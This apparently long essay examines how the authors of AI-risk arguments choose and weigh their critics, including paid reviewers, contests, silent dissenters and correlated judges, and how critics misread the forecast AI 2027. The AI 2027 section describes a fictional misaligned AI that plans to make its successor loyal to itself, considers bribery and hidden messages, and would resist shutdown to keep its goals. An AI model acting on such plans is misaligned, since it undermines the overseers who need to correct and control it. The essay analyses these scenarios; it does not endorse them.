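An author who distrusts agreement from insiders might turn to outsiders who have written about the argument, but these people are self-selected too. In the invented example, 891 readers reject the weaker argument and do not join the field, and 495 do the same with the stronger one. Suppose 2% of each group are annoyed enough to write a rebuttal, and no other outsider writes anything. The author will find about 18 rebuttals of the weaker argument and 10 of the stronger one. Every outsider in print is hostile in both cases, so the author can learn nothing about the argument from their hostility, although some of their objections may be excellent. The author will not hear from the largest group, the 873 readers who were unconvinced by the weaker argument and wrote nothing.

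Paying critics can bring in some of that silent majority. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report were paid, and many of them would presumably never have read it otherwise. But a fee selects for people who have time to spare and don't mind who is paying. A professor with a busy laboratory and a low opinion of the subject will often decline. The payer will also tend to approach people it has heard of.

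Critics are easiest to find in the author's network, and people there usually have the context, but somebody still has to ask them. In a 2012 online discussion, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, the new director of the Institute (later MIRI) described phoning its official advisers. Most of them told him that nobody from the Institute had asked for their advice before.

### Prize contests

An open contest can attract critics the organisers have never heard of. In 2022 effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on AI risk, held an open contest for criticism of itself. The contest drew 341 entries and awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of them. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and another went to work on the cost-effectiveness model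 of GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

Such contests favour people who would have written anyway. The average payment per entry was about $350, or about $9 an hour for an entry that took 40 hours, and most authors earned nothing. That will not attract a consultant or a senior academic who has no interest in the subject, but it suits readers of the movement's online forum, who know the debates and enjoy them. A contest can find unknown critics, but mostly among people who already follow the subject.

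Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered much more per essay. It awarded $225,000 to six essays on two questions: how likely artificial general intelligence was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if it arrived by 2070. A panel of the foundation's staff judged the entries by how much they informed the panel's thinking. Two essays won first prizes of $50,000 each. In one, Halperin, Chow and Mazlish argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. In the other, Quintin Pope denied that human evolution gives evidence for a sudden failure of alignment. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* won a third prize.

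Most of the winners argued that advanced AI would arrive later or pose less risk than worried insiders expect, so a foundation worried about AI did pay people to disagree with it. The panel still decided which disagreements to pay for, and an essay that rejected the two questions as badly chosen would have had a harder time winning.

### Critics who keep quiet

Some people have objections and the knowledge to back them, but don't publish. The best-known account of why is *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), which is about existential risk research generally rather than AI alone. Cremer and Kemp argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the most influential in the field, and argued that its moral values shaped its analysis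 of risk.

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post that accompanied the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that the published version was the 28th and that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper. They had sought out about half of the reviewers expecting them to be sceptical. Many gave careful and useful comments, while others accused the two of lacking rigour and of bad intentions. Some, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Several people thanked them in private and asked not to be named.

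They also reported that how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism was the best predictor of a hostile review. They gave no figures, and authors are not neutral judges of hostility to their own work. If they are right, identifying with the movement predicted hostility better than expertise did. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) later described the field as funded, populated and driven by effective altruists, and said that disagreeing with some of the movement's core assumptions had become exhausting.

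The replies beneath the post were mostly friendly. One commenter offered to fund critical work on effective altruism. A grantmaker wrote that such criticism would not count against the two or their institutions in his decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had told the two that funders would be upset did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, which also makes grants, said that it wanted to pay for critiques.

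These assurances do not contradict Cremer and Kemp, who said they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. Funders can tolerate criticism while senior researchers, who depend on their money, advise younger colleagues not to take the risk. Critics will keep quiet if they believe that speaking is dangerous, even if it isn't. The effect on an author is the same as when dissenters leave the field. If six of the nine dissenting specialists in the earlier example say nothing, a poll of published opinions will find that 30 out of 33 agree.

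Another commenter thought the paper was poor, saying that it covered too much and often asserted that a case against the techno-utopian approach existed without making it. The same commenter argued that funders may properly stop paying people who make bad arguments, but admitted that it is hard to tell a bad criticism from a criticism of one's own outlook. One person replied that funders should not require agreement with their views, and another asked why an animal rights funder shouldn't favour applicants who care about animals. The episode is hard to judge mainly because a weak paper is hard to tell from an unwelcome one. A senior scholar who says "this isn't ready" may be giving an honest opinion of the draft or protecting a grant, and may not know which.

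Almost all the evidence comes from one side and concerns people it does not name. A 2023 post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, makes the broader claim that few deep critiques get funding and that some critics have faced pressure from their superiors. It relies partly on Cremer and Kemp's account, so it is not fully independent evidence. The 2023 contest is evidence for the other side, but its winners disputed probabilities, whereas Cremer and Kemp attacked the field's methods and called for its big funding bodies to be broken up. A foundation could welcome essays on AI timelines and still be unreceptive to criticism like theirs.

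### A critic who changed sides

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and met supporters of the Singularity Institute that year. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He did not think the Institute was a good use of a donor's money, though he said he was open to changing his mind in either direction.

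Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, opened the 2012 discussion and set out his objections at length. He argued that the Institute's claims were wrong and poorly supported, and that its staff might be unsuited to the task. One of his main points was that the Institute assumed future AI would be an agent, which acts on its own plans, when it could be a tool, which works out options and leaves the decision to a person. The Institute's director read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never answered clearly. Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour.

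He explained his later change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2016. In 2012 he had treated the lack of endorsements from relevant experts as strong evidence against the Institute. He assumed that some community of computer scientists had good counterarguments and hadn't bothered to state them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of seeming unserious, and often had no concrete reason for dismissing it.

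The reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* strengthened that impression. Karnofsky would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it attracted a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. None of the AI researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky saw used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field was the natural home of expertise on these risks.

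An author or a funder could easily make his mistake. Outside experts who say nothing about an argument may have refuted it privately, but they may equally never have looked at it.

Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy and a larger bet that year than its other focus areas. That September, he summarised the reversal in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*.

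A sceptic who changes his mind is better evidence for an argument than another specialist who accepted it from the start. Karnofsky had published his reasons for scepticism beforehand. One of them implied that experts had good objections, but he looked for these and did not find them. He says he was also influenced by improvements at the Institute and by the growth of machine learning methods that seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He adds that a changing social circle played a relatively minor part; one of his housemates had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Neither he nor anyone else is well placed to measure that last influence.

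His story is also well known partly because of how it ended. A sceptic who read the same material in 2012, stayed unconvinced and lost interest would have had no reason to write a long document about it.

When Karnofsky changed sides, the field gained a major funder and lost one of its best-informed outside critics. He also came to think that critics who shared his basic premises were especially useful and that the effective altruism community was the most logical place to find them, though he still valued people who questioned the whole idea of doing as much good as possible. Five years later, Open Philanthropy, which he helped run, invited the reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

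## What critics who share the author's premises miss

People who accept an argument are the most likely to join its field, so an author's critics often already agree with much of the argument when they start reading. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, and a simple formula shows how much weaker.

### How many critics a panel is worth

Suppose that *n* critics each judge the same questions, such as the probabilities of an argument's premises. A critic's error is the gap between their judgement and the truth. The symbol ρ (rho) stands for the correlation between two critics' errors over many questions, averaged over all pairs of critics. It is 0 if one critic's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together. The effective number of independent judgements is then

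*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Twelve reviewers with an average pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.1 are equivalent to 12 / 2.1, or about 5.7, independent reviewers. With a ρ of 0.5, they are equivalent to 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8.

The formula holds because averaging reduces only the private part of each critic's error, not the part common to the group. If one critic's average squared error is 1, ρ is the common part. When ρ is 0.5, averaging twelve critics shrinks the private part from 0.5 to about 0.04 and leaves the common part at 0.5, so the average of the twelve has a squared error of about 0.54. Two independent critics would do slightly better, with 0.5. As the panel grows, the private part approaches zero and the effective number of critics approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

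| Number of critics | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how correlated errors limit the information gained by adding more sources of any kind. In the table, going from twelve critics to a hundred adds almost no information if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5.

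ρ is the correlation between critics' errors, so two critics who agree because they are both right do not raise it. Calculating ρ requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can calculate it for the reviewers of an AI strategy argument.

Researchers can measure how much the errors of AI judges overlap by giving them tasks with accepted answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.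 Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators on this task was 5.8 independent judges, so human reviewers' errors may be less correlated than the models'.

More skilled judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Three strong models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six strong models was equivalent to 1.9, and adding five weaker ones raised this to 3.8.

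Adding the weaker models did not always improve the verdict, though. On that set of questions, a majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a second set, about the safety of answers, the strong models were barely better than the weak ones, and the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0% for the strong panel. If people behave similarly, the value of adding less expert critics depends on how much expertise helps with the question.

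### Faults that nobody is looking for

The effective number of critics is always at least one, however similar the critics are. It therefore overstates the scrutiny that a shared premise receives, because there may be no critics looking for faults in that premise.

Suppose a premise is false, and any critic who examines it has a 20% chance of noticing. If twelve critics examine it independently, the chance that at least one notices is 93%. But if all twelve accept the premise so readily that they never examine it, the chance is zero, and it would still be zero with 1,200 such critics. Adding one critic who doubted the premise enough to examine it would raise the chance to 20%.

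An average correlation can conceal this problem. If critics disagreed about five premises but made the same mistake about a sixth, the average over all six would still look low. Correlation also measures only how errors vary around each critic's average, so ρ would not change if every critic overestimated every AI risk by ten percentage points. Hossain and colleagues found a related effect among their AI judges. When errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the panel's majority decisions became less reliable.

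A probable example from AI strategy is the Singularity Institute's assumption that future AI would be an agent, which Karnofsky challenged in 2012. The assumption may have been right, and Karnofsky himself later gave it more credit, but its proponents had not clearly defended it in public until an outsider asked them to.

Reviewers have limited time and tend to spend it where an argument looks doubtful. A form can help counter this habit by requiring a response to every premise, as when Carlsmith's reviewers had to put a probability on each of his six. But a form can cover only the premises its writer has noticed, and a premise that author and critics all take for granted may never have been written down.

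### What studies of scientific review found

Scientific peer review leaves many records, which researchers have used to test whether people close to a piece of work judge it differently. Three large studies have done this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, obtained the review files of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal tells reviewers to judge whether a study is scientifically valid, not whether it is important. The researchers measured each reviewer's distance from a manuscript's authors in the co-authorship network, where a former co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. They scored each recommendation from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept) and compared reviewers of the same manuscript.

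Reviewers gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer they were to the authors. By the researchers' estimate, former co-authors recommended rejection 7.1% of the time and the most distant reviewers 20.4%. Teplitskiy and colleagues think schools of thought, groups of scientists who share views about contested questions and about which methods to trust, explain this better than favours to friends. Favours could explain why co-authors were lenient, but people two steps away had little to gain and were also kinder than people further off. The researchers give the example of a committee that judged physics grants, where one member asked for more reports because all the original referees came from one camp.

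The study did not measure how good the manuscripts were, so the close reviewers may have been too kind or the distant ones too harsh. Closeness also explained less than 1% of the disagreement between reviewers of the same manuscript.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at an American medical school that found the opposite pattern. In it, 142 of the school's leading researchers scored short research proposals about diseases of the hormone system on a scale from 1 to 10. Some had published on these diseases and others worked in unrelated areas of medicine. Each received 15 of the 150 proposals at random. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals, and the proposal writers did not know who was judging. The study measured an evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing the proposal's standard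 subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers.

Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the difference cannot come from weak proposals going to experts. Boudreau and colleagues also checked whether evaluators were marking down their rivals. Rivalry should have made evaluators especially harsh towards highly original work close to their own, but the researchers found no such effect. They concluded that experts notice more, and that much of what they notice is faults. Anyone can easily see a proposal's promise, but it takes knowledge of the subject to see why an experiment will fail.

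They also found that evaluators gave the most original proposals lower scores, by a similar margin whether their expertise was close to the subject or far from it. This may have been a mistake, but unusual proposals may also be worse on average. If it was a mistake, expertise in the subject did not protect against it.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li studied both effects at once. She linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that had judged them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good applicants attract more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused relatedness with quality. But the committees have both permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications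 but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whose work the same number of reviewers had cited, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent.

Bias from each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1% in this draft, and by 2.2% in the published version according to Teplitskiy and colleagues. To measure the benefit of expertise, Li needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. She used citations to papers that the applicants published on the same subject soon afterwards, too early for the grant to have made a difference. Reviewers favoured related applicants even after she allowed for quality, but the correlation between committees' scores and quality was also more than 50% higher when a permanent member was related to the applicant.

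Removing the influence of related reviewers would therefore remove both their favouritism and their knowledge. Li estimated that this would lower the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%. In the published abstract of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly" exceed the harm from bias.

Li measures quality by citations, which come from the same community as the reviewers. If a whole field wrongly accepted a premise, people would keep citing papers that relied on it until somebody exposed the error, and her method would count the reviewers who approved those papers as well informed. Her result is good evidence that insiders can tell better work from worse by their field's standards, but it cannot show whether they would notice that those standards were wrong.

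### Why close reviewers were harsh in one study and kind in the others

The three studies measured different kinds of closeness.

| Study | What made a reviewer close | Did the reviewer know the author's name? | How closer reviewers judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Had written papers with an author, or with an author's co-authors | Yes | More kindly |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Had published on the same subjects | No | More harshly |
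| Li | Had cited the applicant's work | Yes | More kindly, and more accurately |

Boudreau and colleagues came nearest to measuring the effect of context alone, because their experts knew the subject but did not know whose work they were judging. Teplitskiy and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of shared premises, because coauthors tend to agree about how to do science. Citations partly reflect both context and shared premises. On this reading, knowing a subject makes critics more severe, while sharing an author's outlook makes them more lenient.

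Other differences between the studies could also have played a part. The NIH committees discussed applications openly and could see applicants' names, and Boudreau and colleagues mention both as possible reasons why their result differs from Li's. Names are probably not the whole explanation, because experiments that hid authors' names from reviewers have found small and inconsistent effects. The tasks also differed, since one group judged brief ideas, another finished papers, and the third large applications that often rested on nearly completed work.

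Reviews of AI strategy arguments resemble the *PLOS ONE* and NIH cases more than the experiment. Reviewers usually know whose report they are reading (Garfinkel had already discussed drafts with Carlsmith), and authors often help choose them. At the time, *PLOS ONE* let authors suggest reviewers, and authors had nominated more than half of the former co-authors who reviewed their manuscripts. An AI strategy author who asks colleagues for comments can expect them to know the subject well and to be gentler than strangers with equal knowledge.

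The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI strategy. Even the most distant evaluators at the medical school were accomplished medical researchers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a historian or a civil servant would judge a report on AI. All three studies also measured recommendations and scores, not which faults reviewers found or missed. In biology, a mistaken premise that every reviewer accepts will often spoil an experiment eventually. A premise about how superhuman systems will behave may face no such test until it matters, which makes agreement among reviewers more dangerous in AI strategy than in neuroscience.

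### The case for insiders

Insiders are still worth consulting because they know what the right version looks like and so catch technical slips quickly. Boudreau and colleagues review research in which experts make finer judgements than other people in the same time or less. One forum commenter saw that Bates had averaged his risk estimates in a way that could badly understate the risk, and another caught Yudkowsky misdescribing one of Carlsmith's premises. A reader without the background would have had to work out what the terms meant before noticing either problem.

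Insiders also know which objections authors have already answered. A newcomer to Carlsmith's report might write a page pointing out that humans will design the AI they are worried about, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. Carlsmith raises this point himself and replies to it. An insider can start by asking whether his reply works, and so is more likely to tell him something new.

Insiders can save time by skipping objections they consider answered. But in a small field, the people who decide that an objection has been answered are usually the ones who already found the answer convincing. If the answer was wrong, skipping the objection helps to preserve the error.

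The strongest argument for insiders is that they do attack one another's central premises. Garfinkel's main doubt about Carlsmith's report concerned instrumental convergence, which much of the field's worry depends on. Quintin Pope, who had worked on alignment, attacked another familiar argument in his prize essay on human evolution. Insiders have good reasons to do this, since refuting a well-known colleague brings recognition. People who have staked their careers on a problem also want to know whether it is real, though they have more to lose if it isn't.

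Insiders can be the better choice even when their errors are highly correlated, because the effective number doesn't reflect how large the errors are. If each insider has an average squared error of 1, as before, and outsiders' errors are typically twice as large, each outsider has an average squared error of 4. Twelve insiders with a ρ of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent insiders, and their average has a squared error of 0.54. Twelve outsiders with a ρ of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.7 independent outsiders, but their average has a larger squared error, 0.70. If outsiders' errors were only one and a half times as large as insiders', the outsiders would do better, with a squared error of 0.39. Nobody has measured how much an insider's background improves judgements about the future of AI, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

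The insiders' disagreements also have limits. Soares and Garfinkel disagreed widely about the size of the risk, but both accepted that Carlsmith's question was worth answering. Cremer and Kemp, who questioned the field's methods, reported hostility from some reviewers.

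## What critics without the background get wrong

Outsiders can question premises that every insider accepts, but they are also more likely to misunderstand what a premise claims. An objection based on such a misunderstanding doesn't count as rejecting the premise. Authors have a motive to dismiss objections as misreadings, so their word is not enough to settle whether a critic misread a premise or rejected it.

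*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known forecast, tells the story of a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its five authors, had reviewed Carlsmith's report. In August 2025 SE Gyges, a critic who follows AI research closely, wrote a long response arguing that nearly every important detail was wrong and that the story resembled an investor pitch for OpenAI. S.K., a LessWrong reader, reposted the response there and added comments wherever Gyges seemed to have made a mistake.

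In the comments on *AGI Probably Not 2027*, S.K. told Kokotajlo that the response was based on "a series of misunderstandings". Kokotajlo expected to agree with most of S.K.'s corrections but asked S.K. to post them as a personal opinion. The scenario's text supports only some of the corrections.

### Ways to misread an argument

Critics without the background can mistake a technical term for an ordinary word. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027 but keeps its human engineers. Gyges asked how an AI could be superhuman and still need them, and when a superhuman AI researcher appeared in September, complained that the AI had already been superhuman twice. Gyges took "superhuman" to mean better than people at more or less everything, as most people would. But AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do,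 only faster and more cheaply. Deciding which experiments are worth running is a separate skill, which OpenBrain's AI systems master later.

Other critics attack a popular summary of the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. That is a fair criticism of the films, but it would not be a good reason to dismiss Carlsmith's report, because none of his six premises mentions consciousness.

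Some critics overlook qualifications that the author has stated. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI assistants let it improve its algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 than it would without them. Gyges offered to bet any amount of money that OpenAI would not progress 50% faster than its competitors. The sentence that gives the figure also gives the right comparison, which is with OpenBrain's own progress without AI assistants, and a fold-out box explains it again. Gyges also objected to a line about the AI systems of 2025 functioning "more like employees", and said that the authors had completely failed to acknowledge how much supervision such systems need. The scenario's next paragraph describes these systems as unreliable in practice.

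A critic may also raise an objection that the author has already answered. The scenario's misaligned system, Agent-4, could escape from its datacentre but stays because it expects to be trusted with designing its successor, and plans to make that successor loyal to itself. Gyges compared Agent-4 to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and said that the authors never explain why it stays, but the scenario gives the reason in the same passage.

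The most common objection that already has a standard reply may be that people can always switch a dangerous AI off. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed with this. The reply is that a system with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the objective afterwards, so a capable system might behave well until nobody could stop it. This reply may be wrong, but a critic who doesn't mention it gives the author nothing new to consider.

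Gyges is only partly an outsider, having read the LessWrong community's writings for years, and told its members that their jargon was unlikely to be a problem. Avoiding most of these mistakes didn't require specialist knowledge, so a critic can know much of the field's context and still misread a particular text.

### Restating the objection

Restating an objection with the author's own definitions and qualifications shows whether the critic misread the argument or rejected a premise. If the restated objection no longer contradicts anything the argument needs, the critic misread it. Otherwise, the critic has rejected a premise, and any mistake in the original objection matters much less.

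For example, when S.K. pointed out the mistake about the 50% figure, Gyges admitted it at once, then added that AI assistants also would not make OpenAI's research 50% faster than it would otherwise have been. This objection is premise rejection because it contradicts what the authors wrote.

S.K. had claimed that the mistake invalidated the two arguments that followed it, but both are still relevant. The first, that competitors' coding models were about as good as OpenAI's, does not bear on the 50% figure, though it does bear on the further claim that OpenBrain is pulling ahead of its rivals. The second, that writing code is seldom what holds research back, is a reason to doubt any large speed-up, whatever it is compared with.

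The table applies the same test to other objections from Gyges.

| Original objection | Restated in the authors' terms | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that needs human engineers isn't superhuman | An AI could not be the best coder in the world and still be poor at choosing experiments | Little, since Gyges also thinks that coding is a small part of research |
| Agent-4 sits idle | Agent-4 would not rely on designing its successor when it could also make money, bribe executives or leave hidden messages | A real disagreement about how a misaligned AI would behave |
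| AI systems of 2025 are nothing like employees | Unreliable AI agents are not even closer to employees than the chatbots of 2024 were | A dispute about whether so loose a comparison predicts anything |
| The authors credit OpenAI with a method that Anthropic published | A footnote saying that Anthropic calls its version a "Constitution" gives too little credit | A minor complaint about attribution |

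S.K. missed some of the best replies. On the comparison with employees, S.K. cited benchmark scores but neither the paragraph about unreliability nor the footnote about Anthropic.

S.K. was also wrong about at least one correction. Gyges had objected that the scenario "predicts" defence contracts that already existed when it came out in April 2025. S.K. replied that the article Gyges linked to had appeared nine days after the scenario, then found that the article dated from December 2024 and withdrew the point. In the version Gyges quoted, the Department of Defense "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain in late 2026. In the current version, the department scales up its contracts, which deals with the objection. Someone comparing the complaint with the current text could easily think Gyges had misread it, so an apparent misreading has to be checked against the version the critic read.

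### How "you have misread me" can protect a weak premise

An author can answer almost any objection by saying that he meant something milder. Suppose an author argues that AI will do most office work by 2030 and that governments should therefore set up an emergency fund for the unemployed. A critic lists office jobs that AI is nowhere near doing. The author replies that he only meant that AI will help with most office work. That claim is easier to defend, but it no longer supports the fund. Whenever an author corrects a critic this way, someone should put the corrected claim back into the argument and check whether the conclusion still follows.

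Gyges raised this problem in a footnote, arguing that the comparison with employees predicted nothing that had not already happened if it was a metaphor, and was false if it was meant literally. The authors could reply that the scenario's later events don't depend on that sentence, which is probably true, but they could not cite the sentence as a successful forecast.

A large amount of supporting material can also make a premise harder to challenge. *AI 2027* has footnotes, fold-out boxes and separate supplements on timelines, computing power, security and AI goals. When Gyges doubted that superhuman coders would speed up research as *AI 2027* describes, S.K. recommended the supplement on how quickly AI would improve. Gyges replied that *AI 2027* was simply wrong about how much difference better coding tools make. The supplement may well contain a good answer, but referring a critic to it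 only helps if somebody then says what the answer is.

Authors are sometimes responsible for a misreading. The title *AI 2027* suggests a forecast that advanced AI will arrive in 2027, but that was only the year the authors thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Gyges called 2027 an "optimistic average" of the authors' predictions, which is an understandable mistake. In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top "to prevent misunderstandings". When several careful readers make the same mistake, the author should rewrite the sentence, but can still ask whether the readers' objections hold once the mistake is corrected.

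### Fluency in a field without working in it

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, enough command of the field's language to discuss that work intelligently with the people who do it. Interactional expertise would help outside critics. Collins acquired it by spending many years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics himself.

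Collins adapted Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game to test for this. A member of the field sends written questions to a real member and to a pretender, without knowing which is which. The pretender passes if judges do no better than chance at telling them apart. In 2006 Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

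An author could test whether a critic understands the argument by giving the critic and a colleague the same questions about it and asking other insiders to guess who wrote which answers. The test needs several judges. If each had an 80% chance of spotting the critic, a single judge would be fooled 20% of the time, but a majority of five independent judges would be fooled only about 6% of the time. Few authors could find five willing judges for every critic, so this method suits a large review better than an ordinary draft.

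In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan suggested a related test, which he called the ideological Turing test. Paul Krugman, another economist, had claimed that liberals could describe conservative views accurately but that conservatives could not do the same for liberal ones. Caplan proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Readers who guessed at random would find the impostor one time in six.

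Caplan's test measures whether someone can present a view they reject as its supporters would, which does not require general fluency in a field. In a simple version for an AI strategy argument, the critic would write a page defending the author's conclusion, and people who believe that conclusion would try to pick out the critic's page from others written by believers. Carlsmith's reviewers had an easier task because they only had to summarise his main argument. The test also applies to authors. An author who thinks economists are confused about AI should be able to write a page that economists would accept as their own.

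Neither test determines whether a critic is right. Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk have kept disagreeing even after they managed to summarise each other's arguments. Fluency can also take years to acquire, by which time the critic may be an insider. Gyges knew the vocabulary and might well have passed a general test about AI safety, so a question about the text itself, such as "50% faster than what?", would have been a better check.

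### How much AI experts know about AI safety

Field's survey measured how much background one important group of potential outside critics has. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and nearly all the rest were doctoral students. About two thirds of respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

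Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from mainstream machine learning. The table shows how many had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
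| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different objectives to seek the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend directly on which others | 41% |

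Almost two thirds of these experts could not have stated Garfinkel's doubt about instrumental convergence in the field's own terms. But the last two rows show that many of them didn't know some textbook machine learning terms either, so not knowing a term is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand a field. They may also have known the idea without its name, since about half of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

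Field's abstract wrongly states that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard of it. A critic who relied on the abstract would be objecting to Field's inaccurate summary rather than his results.

Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety ideas tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. This conclusion would suit AI safety researchers, because it attributes disagreement to what sceptics haven't read. His evidence for it is also thin. The 15% is only about four people, and the correlation between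 knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

It is also unclear whether learning the vocabulary makes people worry about AI, since people who already worry have more reason to learn it. The few safety researchers, who were both worried and well read, may account for part of the correlation.

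Field also ran a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short passages, including a summary of alignment worries by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Aschenbrenner, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report three years earlier. The comparison passage was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance explained the scepticism, as he proposed, the passages about AI risk should have reduced it, but opinions barely changed. However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and they had read for less than five minutes.

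Some of the written objections to the passages weren't misreadings. One respondent complained of naive extrapolation from a graph and pointed out that Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, would eventually require impossibly small transistors. Many forecasts depend on AI trends continuing, and a reader can doubt that premise without knowing any safety terms.

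The survey's response rate was about 10%, so it probably overrepresents people interested in the subject, and familiarity among machine learning researchers in general may have been even lower. Field published the results in February 2025 and warns that experts' beliefs can change quickly as AI advances, so the percentages are probably out of date.

### Economists who reviewed a report on explosive growth

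Academics can review an AI strategy argument without misreading it, and a group of economists did so in 2021. Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, assessed for Open Philanthropy how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At 30% a year the economy doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at 3%, which is closer to its recent rate.

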